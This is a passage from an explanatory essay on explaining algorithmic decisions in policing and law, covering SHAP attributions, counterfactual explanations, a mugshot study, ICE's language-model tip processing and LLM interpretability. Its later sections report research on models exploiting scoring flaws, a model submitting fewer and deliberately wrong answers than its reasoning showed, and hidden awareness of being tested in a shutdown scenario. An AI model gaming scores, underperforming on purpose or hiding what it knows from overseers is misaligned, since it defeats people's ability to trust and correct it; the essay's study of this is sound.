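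The choice of these ten is also arbitrary. Since all 120 signals contribute the same amount, there are more than 100 trillion equally correct lists of ten, and the software might pick one by alphabetical order. Real weights would vary, so a list of the ten largest would account for more of the total. But if ten signals had three times the weight, at 0.18 each, and the total stayed at 7.2, those ten would still account for only a quarter of it. The agency could make the notice much less misleading by adding one sentence that gives the percentage of the total that the listed signals account for.

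An attribution also reproduces any mistake in the score, because it describes the classifier's sum. The traveler whose 120 signals were really 12 facts, each recorded ten times, would get the same numbers as if they were 120 separate facts. Somebody would probably spot the double counting if his notice listed a single arrest ten times, but it would stay hidden if the notice listed ten different facts.

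A signal that contributes a large share of the score may not have affected the agency's decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) distinguishes explaining a score from explaining a decision. In one of its examples, an attribution shows that income and loan amount mattered most when a lender refused someone credit. The applicant still can't tell whether changing one of them, or even both, would have changed the decision.

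### Compared with whom?

Every attribution compares the person with a baseline, the values the method substitutes for signals it treats as unknown. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation that differ only in their baseline. Some replace an unknown signal with zero or the average. Others draw values from past records, either from everyone or only from people similar to the person being assessed. None was best on every measure, and the version that used zeros ranked signals differently from those that drew on real records.

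The choice of baseline can greatly change a signal's contribution. If the agency compares the driver of a rental car with everyone on the highway, the rental contributes +0.28. But the agency may only have full records for cars that officers stopped, and perhaps 80% of those were rentals. Against that baseline, the rental contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.08. The driver, the model and the score are the same, but the rental now looks trivial because rentals are common among people whom officers already suspected.

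*RelShap* (2026) holds that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as it resembles the training data. That is reasonable for a lender whose records resemble its applicants, but in policing the training data often differ from the general public. Durham's force built HART from people it had arrested, so a suspect with an average record for an arrested person would get an attribution near zero for past offenses. If the reference data came from the general public, the same record might be the main reason for the forecast.

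How a developer stores a signal can also change how important it looks in an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that grouping values into ranges, as one might do with ages, can have this effect.

### Dividing the blame among related signals

Overlapping signals cause another difficulty. Suppose 10% of people have an arrest that appears in both a local and a federal database, and the classifier gives the local record a weight of 1.0 and ignores the federal one. For someone with such an arrest, if SHAP fills in unknown signals from the whole population, the local record gets 0.9 and the federal record gets 0. If it fills them in only from people who match the known signals, each record gets 0.45, because anyone who knows about the federal record can infer the local one.

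Both answers are defensible. The first describes what the classifier computes, but it requires SHAP to score imaginary people whose arrest appears in only one database. The second reflects how the records occur together in real life, but it might lead someone to correct a federal record that has no effect on the score. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlation alone can make these two versions disagree, even about a signal that enters the model as a simple weighted term.

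Training adds to the arbitrariness because it can give ten copies of the same fact weights as different as +0.50 and −0.44. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two closely related signals a positive value and the other a negative one, which makes SHAP's list of top signals hard to trust.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two signals are interchangeable, no ranking of signals can be faithful to the model, stable when a developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it puts every signal above or below every other. The result applies to rankings of signals across everyone a model scores, and they verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. One round of training may produce a model that relies more on the first signal, and the next round a model that relies more on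 the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or rank the two signals as tied.

The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proposes training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which cuts reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable signals as tied. For a score made of many weak signals, a tie is often accurate. But the average describes the whole set of models and may not match the single model the agency used to flag the driver.

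### When explanations disagree

Data scientists ran into conflicting attributions well before anyone proved theorems about them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 people who use attribution methods at work, and 21 had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data that included seven signals for each of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS. They trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of signals were negatively correlated for some defendants, so signals near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

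Explanation methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 signals, and even more on news articles, where each word is a signal. This suggests that disagreement may also be a serious problem for systems with thousands of signals. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

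*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many of these conflicts mean little because the methods measure different things, even when the classifier is a plain weighted sum. A method based on gradients measures how fast the score changes as a signal changes, so it gives the rental car its weight of 0.4. SHAP gives 0.28 because it also accounts for how common rental cars are. Neither number is wrong, which is a good defense of the methods, but it doesn't help a defendant whose notice lists the "most important factors" without specifying the kind of importance. Agreement between methods wouldn't settle the matter either, since methods that agree can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out.

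More recent work has found that a single method can give different top signals for the same person. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different random sample of 100 records as the baseline. For one neural network, on a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the top signal differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top signal stayed first about 96% of the time. The attributions themselves changed very little between runs. The order probably changed because many signals had nearly equal attributions, which is to be expected in a score built from weak signals, so a small change was enough to reorder them. Larger samples help, but the calculation is slow. One run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a specialized processor.

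Different models can make the same prediction for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets and used SHAP to rank the inputs by how much they contributed to each prediction. The paper compares these rankings between pairs of models in cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5. On the COMPAS data, prior convictions ranked first among the reasons a model made of decision trees rated defendants as high risk, while age ranked first for logistic regression.

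SHAP may have described both models correctly, since they can reach the same prediction in different ways. But it matters a great deal to the defendant which model the court happens to use. A defendant who learns that prior convictions were the main reason can check the record for errors, while one who learns that it was age usually has nothing to check.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

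People who read an attribution often want to know whether changing a signal would raise or lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for many models, SHAP can't reliably show this.

A signal can get the same SHAP attribution whether the score rises or falls as that signal increases. Suppose a model uses only age. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score, so age's attribution equals the whole difference. If a 30-year-old scores one point above average, age gets +1 whether the score is still rising with age at 30 or peaked at 25 and is falling.

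The main theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and a baseline score. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each signal, then each signal gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. The theorem concerns any two ways a person's score could respond to modest changes in a signal, such as rising and falling. If the family of models is flexible enough, no test based only on the attribution can tell the two apart better than guessing. More exactly, the test's lowest detection rate across those models is never higher than its highest false alarm rate.

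The proof applies to any family of models that can combine any behavior near the person with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. It keeps the model unchanged near the person and changes how it treats people quite unlike them until the attribution reaches a chosen value.

The theorem doesn't cover weighted sums, which attributions describe correctly, or yes-or-no signals, because it assumes that a signal can take more than a few values. Both exceptions apply to the 200-signal classifier, and the problem with its notice is that ten items cover so little. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to HART either, because HART's forecasts change in steps rather than along lines, although a similar argument could probably be made with steps. It also doesn't cover LIME, which lacks the two properties. The theorem is about the whole family of models, so it doesn't prove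 that SHAP will mislead people about a particular trained network.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict which direction the output would move when a signal changed, and whether it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but not reliably.

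Their alternative is to change the signal, run the model again, and see how the output changes. For a fairly smooth model with ten signals, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where a small change matters, with no false alarms. An agency that operates the model could do this, but the person the model flagged usually couldn't.

### What attribution is good for

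All these problems arise even when the operator is trying to explain the model honestly. An operator can also produce explanations that hide what a model uses, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a demonstration of this on recidivism data.

The strongest argument for attribution is that developers can use it to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test but reached 69% on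 the web pages, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on web pages.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, and ten trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

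The same check could catch serious errors in a police model. Suppose the training files include a form that officers complete only after they find contraband. The model would look very accurate in testing but be useless on the road, and the form would probably appear at the top of nearly every list. A banned input, such as nationality, might show up in the same way. The developer can then remove the signal, retrain the model and see whether the problem is gone. It doesn't matter much here that the list is incomplete or that its lower ranks are unstable, because one entry that should not be there is enough to reveal a problem.

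Listing the most important signals works best when the fault lies in a strong signal. Amazon's résumé program spread its bias over many weak signals, and it might be that none of them would have ranked near the top of a list. Caraker and colleagues add that when signals are correlated, using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race or sex can give opposite answers before and after the model is retrained.

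Researchers have begun to apply attribution to police work. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) uses SHAP to show why a model scores particular job advertisements as likely cases of labor exploitation. This seems sensible, since an investigator can go back to the advertisement and judge the suspicious details directly. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) uses a British covenant on AI in policing to assess methods for identifying crimes committed by the same offender. It rates one type of model, the support vector machine, as having only limited explainability, but as "moderately" explainable once SHAP is added. That is too generous as a general rule, because SHAP can be run on practically any model and every black box would then get the same higher rating.

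## Explanations that say what would have changed the result

SHAP can give the same attribution for decisions made under different rules. Suppose a strict agency flags every car that is a rental or took a back road, and a lenient one flags only cars with both signals. For a rental car that took a back road, SHAP divides either agency's decision equally between the two signals. But the driver could have avoided the lenient agency's flag by changing either the car or the route, and would have had to change both to avoid the strict agency's. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a pair of rules like these to argue that people who want to understand a decision need another kind of explanation.

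A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the signals that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused them because they earned £30,000 a year, and would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns a specific fact about their own case, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

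### Removing signals until the flag disappears

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) developed this kind of explanation for a classifier that used 73,730 words as signals to help advertisers avoid web pages with adult content. They defined an explanation as a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the classification but removing only some does not.

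If the classifier is a weighted sum, finding such a set is easy:

1. Rank the signals in the file by how much each one raises the score.
2. Remove the top signal and calculate the score again.
3. If the score is still above the threshold, remove the next signal as well.
4. Stop when the flag disappears. The removed signals are the explanation.

Martens and Provost proved that this procedure always finds the shortest explanation for a weighted sum, because no other set of the same size lowers the score more. Testing every combination would be far slower. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports that a computer doing this for a person with only 34 signals took almost two hours to find a set of six.

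The highway classifier gives a score of 2.4 to a rental car that takes the back road and makes a return trip within a day. If the threshold is 1.2, removing the back road lowers the score to 1.3, which still gets the car flagged. Removing the return trip as well lowers it to 0.4. The driver could therefore learn that the classifier would not have flagged the car if both the back road and the return trip had been absent. An explanation that named the back road and the rental, or the rental and the return trip, would be equally true.

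With other kinds of model, the procedure may miss a shorter set or run out of time. Ramon and colleagues looked for explanations of up to 30 signals in models that predict people's gender from their Facebook Likes. A search of this type found one for 96% of the people flagged by logistic regression, but only 70% of those flagged by a neural network. When they first used LIME to rank the signals, the figure for the neural network rose to 93%. An unreliable ranking can still be a good starting point, because rerunning the model shows whether the removals changed the result.

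Removing a signal is also harder when the classifier assesses people rather than web pages. A developer can delete a word from a page but can't give a suspect no age, so the developer must choose a replacement, such as the average age. That choice affects the explanation, just as the baseline affects SHAP.

### Seven Likes or three hundred

*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a score made of hundreds of weak signals must have a very long counterfactual. It used data that Kosinski and colleagues had shared on 164,883 American Facebook users, who had an average of about 200 Likes each.

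Chen and colleagues built models for 23 traits and flagged the 10% of users with the highest scores for each trait. Without changing the model, they then hid each flagged user's Likes one at a time, starting with the one that raised the score most, and counted how many they had to hide before the user dropped out of the top 10%.

| Average number of Likes to hide | Logistic regression on 100 derived dimensions | Logistic regression on the Likes themselves | Naive Bayes |
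|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 traits | 7.5 | 5.5 | 50.6 |
| Being a gay man | 5.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Being a Democrat | 8.5 | 9.4 | 65.4 |
| Being female | 10.0 | 11.6 | 320.7 |

With logistic regression, hiding a handful of Likes was usually enough to change the result. The removals only have to cancel the part of the score above the threshold, and many flagged people are probably just above it. The weights are also uneven, so the few largest account for much of that excess. Ramon and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 datasets with up to 190,991 signals. For weighted sums, the median explanation never had more than three signals. In the dataset with the longest files, changing the result took a median of 29 removals in random order, instead of three.

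Short explanations are not guaranteed. In that dataset, about 7% of the flagged people had no explanation of 30 signals or fewer. Martens and Provost failed to find one for 16% of their web pages, and they warn that this can happen when a large number of words each provide weak evidence.

The operator's choice of model greatly affects how hard an inference is to undo. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence in full, so if someone likes a band, its singer and three of its albums, hiding one of these Likes leaves the other four in place. To undo the inference that a user was female, Chen and colleagues had to hide an average of 321 Likes. The average user in that group had 209, so the flagged users must have had unusually long lists. Naive Bayes was slightly less accurate than logistic regression, but a company that accepted this loss could make its inferences much harder to undo.

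A police agency could have the same effect without intending it. The traveler whose 120 positive signals were really 12 facts, each recorded ten times, might have someone else's arrest among those facts. Getting one record of the arrest corrected would hardly change his score, and even if he got all ten corrected, the classifier would still rate him as more likely than not to be a smuggler.

False inferences took fewer changes to undo than true ones. With logistic regression on the derived dimensions, Chen and colleagues had to hide an average of 5.6 Likes to undo a false inference and 9.9 to undo a true one. For users flagged as Muslim, the figures were 2.9 and 27.8. Martens and Provost needed an average of 9.2 words to explain a page that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and 15.3 for one it had flagged correctly. This makes sense if people who have a trait show it in much of what they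 do, while people without it get flagged because of a few misleading signals.

A short counterfactual would therefore give an officer reviewing a flag only a weak reason to doubt it. For an IQ of 130 or more, the pattern was reversed, and counterfactuals were longer for false inferences (7.3 Likes) than for true ones (3.4). A short counterfactual may also just mean that the score is close to the threshold, which the officer could see from the score.

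### Who chooses the explanation

The traveler with 200 signals has log-odds of about +1.0, and each of his 120 positive signals contributes 0.06. Suppose the agency flags anyone with a probability above 50%, or log-odds above 0. Removing 16 of his positive signals would leave him at 51%, and removing 17 would bring him just under 50%. The number of removals needed to avoid a flag depends heavily on the threshold. If the agency flagged people above 70%, three would be enough, and if it flagged people above 20%, it would take 40.

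Because the 120 signals all count the same, any 17 of them will do. The number of possible sets is:

120! / (17! × 103!) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰

These sets are all the same size, and all meet both of Martens and Provost's conditions. There could be seven of them in which no two share a signal, since 7 × 17 = 119. The agency could then send true notices to seven travelers with identical files, and no two notices would have an item in common.

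Uneven weights reduce the number of shortest explanations. If ten of the signals had a weight of 0.18, removing any six of those ten would be enough, which gives 210 equally short explanations, still far more than anyone would put in a notice. Martens and Provost's search found an average of 25 explanations per web page, even though they had set it to stop once it had found ten or more.

Someone has to choose which of these explanations the person sees. Fernández-Loría and colleagues build the choice into the search by giving each signal a penalty for being changed, so that the software looks first for explanations with low penalties. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, telling him that a woman would not have received the warning would not help him. Giving his sex an infinite penalty steers the search toward habits he could change.

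This is sensible when a patient and a doctor want the same thing. But an agency that expects a lawsuit could use the same setting to keep a suspect's neighborhood out of every notice. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals instead of one. That would make it harder to hide an embarrassing signal, although the agency would still decide what counts as diverse.

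### Advice for next time or grounds for a challenge

Wachter and colleagues list three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result in the future. Researchers call the last of these recourse. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview can go and find one. She takes for granted that the employer judged her correctly. Contestation means arguing that a past decision was wrong and should be reversed. Huang and Grote point out that recourse assumes cooperation between the person and the decision-maker, while contestation sets them against each other.

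A detained man mainly needs grounds to challenge his detention. He cannot change many of the factors a counterfactual might list, such as his age or an earlier arrest. Other factors describe lawful conduct. A notice that the classifier would not have flagged him without his late fuel stops and visits to a border town amounts to advice to stop doing things he has every right to do. Smugglers could also use that information to avoid being flagged, which gives the agency a reason to withhold it.

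Recourse can still have some value in detention. If housing is one of the model's inputs, a detainee might arrange a place to live before the next review of his case. But that helps only with the next decision, and he may have spent months in custody because of a mistake in the first one.

The advice may not work for long, even for people who can follow it. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, repeated the experiment of hiding Facebook Likes and rechecked the results after users had added new ones. At first, hiding an average of two to eight Likes, depending on the trait, was enough to change the prediction. Later, the model would again have flagged more than 80% of the people it had originally flagged as Republicans, because they had gone on liking similar things. Hiding whole groups of related Likes worked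 for longer. A driver who gives up one back road but keeps the same job and the same relatives might also be flagged again.

An explanation may describe a change that could not happen. HART, for example, records the same violent offense in several signals. A suspect might learn that the forecast would have been lower with one fewer violent offense and everything else unchanged. But nobody could have that record, because removing the offense would also reduce the total number of offenses. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that signals can depend on each other and suggest changing several at once. In this case, that would mean recalculating every signal the offense affects.

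### What a counterfactual can prove

Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision when the data are wrong. European data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate records. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, an organization may hold tens of thousands of items about someone and does not have to say which ones influenced a decision. A counterfactual can show the person which items to check. Wachter and colleagues made this argument well before 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such information can help explain an automated decision.

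Suppose the police tell a suspect that his forecast would have been "moderate" instead of "high" if he had not been arrested in 2019. If the police actually arrested his brother, the suspect knows what to dispute. The police also can't reply that the error made no difference, because they have already said that the arrest changed the forecast.

Counterfactual explanations work when a few signals decide the result. When a score depends on many weak signals of similar weight, a counterfactual can show that no single error changed the result, which helps the agency more than the person flagged. The traveler with 200 signals could prove that any 16 of his positive signals were false, and the agency could truthfully answer that the classifier would have flagged him anyway.

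In August 2026, Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for contesting a decision. The person needs enough information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review it. Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals can provide that information for three kinds of mistake.

A counterfactual can be most powerful in cases of discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that the employer's model would have offered an interview to a white person with the same file, anyone can understand that fact, and it alone may be grounds for a review. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on it even if race was not the main reason for the rejection and a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

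It is hard to find the right counterfactual. A model might reject a non-white woman's application, and still reject it if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept it if both were. Ruling out discrimination would require testing every combination of changes to protected traits. There are seven combinations for three traits and 1,023 for ten. If a police model does not use race as a signal, changing a suspect's race would leave the score the same, even if the suspect's postcode was acting as a proxy for race. One person's counterfactual also cannot show whether a model is biased against a group, because that takes statistics on many people.

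**A pattern that doesn't fit the person** is harder to challenge. Huang and Grote imagine a man whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can make this argument only if he knows a lot about nutrition and his own illness. A nurse who works nights could explain her late fuel stops more easily, but if her notice listed 17 signals, she might have to explain most of them.

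**Errors in the data** are the case that Wachter and colleagues consider most promising, but Huang and Grote are doubtful. A person will discover an error this way only if the counterfactual includes the wrong item. If one of the traveler's 120 positive signals is false and the agency picks 17 at random, the chance that the false one appears in his notice is 14%. Huang and Grote would show people their records and ask them to look for mistakes. This is clearly better for a file of 200 signals, but few people would read a file of tens of thousands to the end, and a counterfactual could at least give them a place to start.

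They propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and some statistics. The agency would then no longer choose the explanation, and the questions could reveal mistakes that a standard notice would miss. For example, a case worker who suspected that the traveler's file repeated the same facts could ask what his score would be if each fact counted only once. The score would drop from 73% to 0.4%, which would surely be enough to justify a review.

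Such a service would require the agency to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision and to pay the case workers. The agency would also have to limit the number of questions, because with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a limit would make the person more likely to run out of questions before finding the error.

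Huang and Grote also assume that the software makes the decision by itself, and their examples come from hiring, medicine and lending. When an official makes the final decision, the person also needs to know what the official did with the output. A counterfactual might show that the classifier would not have flagged a car if it had not taken the back road, but it could not show that the deputy would have let the car go.

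## Explaining neural networks and language models

Attributions and counterfactuals only help people if the signals have names. A driver can dispute a signal such as a late fuel stop, but a neural network that examines photographs takes pixels as its signals, and nobody can dispute a pixel in the same way.

A network also creates its own signals. Its first layer combines neighboring pixels into new values, the next layer combines those values, and so on. Training determines what each value responds to, and nobody labels the results. The 100 dimensions in the Facebook study had no labels either, but an analyst could convert them back into one weight per Like. A neural network can't be reduced to one weight per pixel because the steps between its layers are not plain sums. For example, a network may replace every negative value with zero, so how much one pixel counts depends on the other pixels.

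### What a network learned from mugshots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a way to name some of what such a network learns. They studied pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Using 22,696 cases, they trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the mugshot alone. A second model used the charge, prior record, age and sex.

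Both models were tested on 9,604 other cases, in which judges had jailed 23.3% of defendants. Given one jailed and one released defendant picked at random, the two models together gave the jailed one the higher score 78% of the time. The mugshot network alone did so 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Depending on the measure, the face accounted for between a quarter and almost half of what the models could predict. Known influences, such as sex, race, skin tone and how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

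To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers trained another network to generate realistic mugshots of people who don't exist. They then altered a generated face in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail and changed as little else as possible. This produced pairs of faces that serve as visual counterfactual explanations. In one pair, the prediction was 13% for one face and 41% for the other.

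People who look for a pattern in pictures may invent one, so Ludwig and Mullainathan did not interpret the pairs themselves. They paid 54 people to guess which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them the right answer after each guess. The participants began at little better than chance but reached 67% after 30 pairs. With pairs of real mugshots, participants got only 51% right. When the researchers asked what differed between the altered faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person was. A separate group then rated the real mugshots for grooming, and the network's predictions were lower for better-groomed defendants.

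The researchers repeated the procedure with faces matched for grooming, and about 22% of participants named a heavy or full face. Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often:

| Groups compared | Difference in the share jailed |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter by the network's prediction | 20.4 percentage points |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
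| Least and most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| Arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes | 4.8 |

This was new even to people who work with defendants. The researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and race was the only aspect of appearance that anyone mentioned. When these staff looked at real mugshots, they predicted the judges' decisions about as accurately as the network did, but few of them mentioned grooming or a heavy face.

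The two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what it learned is still unidentified. More rounds might find more features, but only those that the generator can depict and people can describe.

The study explains how judges behave, but it doesn't justify jailing anyone. The network was trained on judges' decisions, so a court that used it to decide who goes to jail would copy the judges' habits, including any preference for tidy defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan also checked whether judges might be using faces as a clue to the risk of another arrest. The network's predictions correlated with rearrest among released defendants, but the relationship would have had to be nearly twice as strong to account for the judges' decisions. They conclude only tentatively that the judges were making a mistake, because nobody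 knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

The study also cannot explain why a judge jailed a particular defendant, because grooming and a heavy face together explain only about 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions. The researchers did not establish that either feature caused those decisions, although volunteers playing the judge in an experiment were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs had been randomly altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced.

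### Language models in the tip line

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then summarize or sort documents without further training for the task. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used such models since spring 2025 to process tips from the public, according to NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects*. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* states that analysts see a summary before they read the tip itself, and that the system helps staff find tips recommended for urgent categories. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the models can also translate tips.

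According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, the software comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, and runs on commercial language models that have not been trained on agency data. The models learned from text collected for other purposes, so an auditor has no file of old tips and their outcomes to examine, whereas an auditor of an ordinary classifier can ask for the past cases that determined its weights.

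The department rates tip processing as "not high-impact", though it gives the high-impact label to an ICE tool that uses a language model to score job applicants. When it exempts tools that would normally count as high-impact, it usually argues that they only support a decision. But a summary can influence a decision. Suppose a recently fired restaurant worker sends a tip accusing the owner of hiring people illegally, and mentions the firing near the end. If the summary omits the firing, an analyst may take the tip more seriously than it deserves. Anyone can catch that omission by comparing the summary with the tip, but finding out why a model recommended one tip as urgent and not another is much harder.

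ICE may come to rely on language models for more than tips. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, already uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. In August 2026, the agency asked companies about software that would let investigators search billions of communications, location and financial records with questions in ordinary language. The request was market research, not a commitment to buy, according to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*.

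### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it marked a tip as urgent is the simplest way to get an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what led to the answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Either text can still read like an official's reasons for a decision.

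*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports an experiment on models that exploited flaws in how their answers were scored. Training the models to disclose this in their reasoning reduced the rate of undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. Training can therefore make written reasoning much more likely to reveal a particular influence. But the reasoning of a model trained this way might still not mention that a foreign-sounding name affected how the model sorted a tip.

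A model's reasoning sometimes doesn't match its answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an example from research by the AI company OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. A model listed all ten correct answers to a question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones. An official who read only the reasoning would have been wrong about what the model did.

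In 2026, the AI company Anthropic compared what its model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with a reading of its internal activity. In one test, the model was given information that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the internal reading included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the rate of such unstated awareness was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The same method gave readings of up to about 4% in ordinary use, so a result just above 5% may be mostly noise.

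Written reasoning is a better guide when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Sorting a tip is probably not that hard. Fewer tasks now require written steps, too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

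### Reading the activity inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they mean. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first looked for individual units, or neurons, that each stood for one concept, such as cats, but didn't find them. From 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, but different teams produced different maps of the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

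Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey sees more promise in translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to study:

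1. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description.
2. The second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt list gets closer to the original.

The description has to carry information about the activations to allow a good reconstruction. But training directly rewards only the reconstruction, not whether the description is accurate or even readable. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. For example, they made the test scenarios more realistic, and the readings of test awareness changed as they had predicted.

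This method has already helped find faults. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no obvious reason, and the descriptions helped researchers trace the problem to malformed training data.

The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation. A similar reading might show that ICE's model had inferred an accused person's nationality from their name. Because a model can represent a fact without using it, an expert would still have to change the name and run the model again to test whether nationality affected how the model sorted the tip.

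The tools are changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of another method, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, some noisy enough to corrupt the result. Two experts using different versions might therefore give a court different readings of the same model. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

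Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the whole network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in the largest models, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one language model have one main function. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

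If Cammarata is right, researchers could name the internal signals. But a language model with a million well-labeled neurons could still be as hard to follow as Burrell's spam filter, whose signals were all ordinary words.

### What a court could be given

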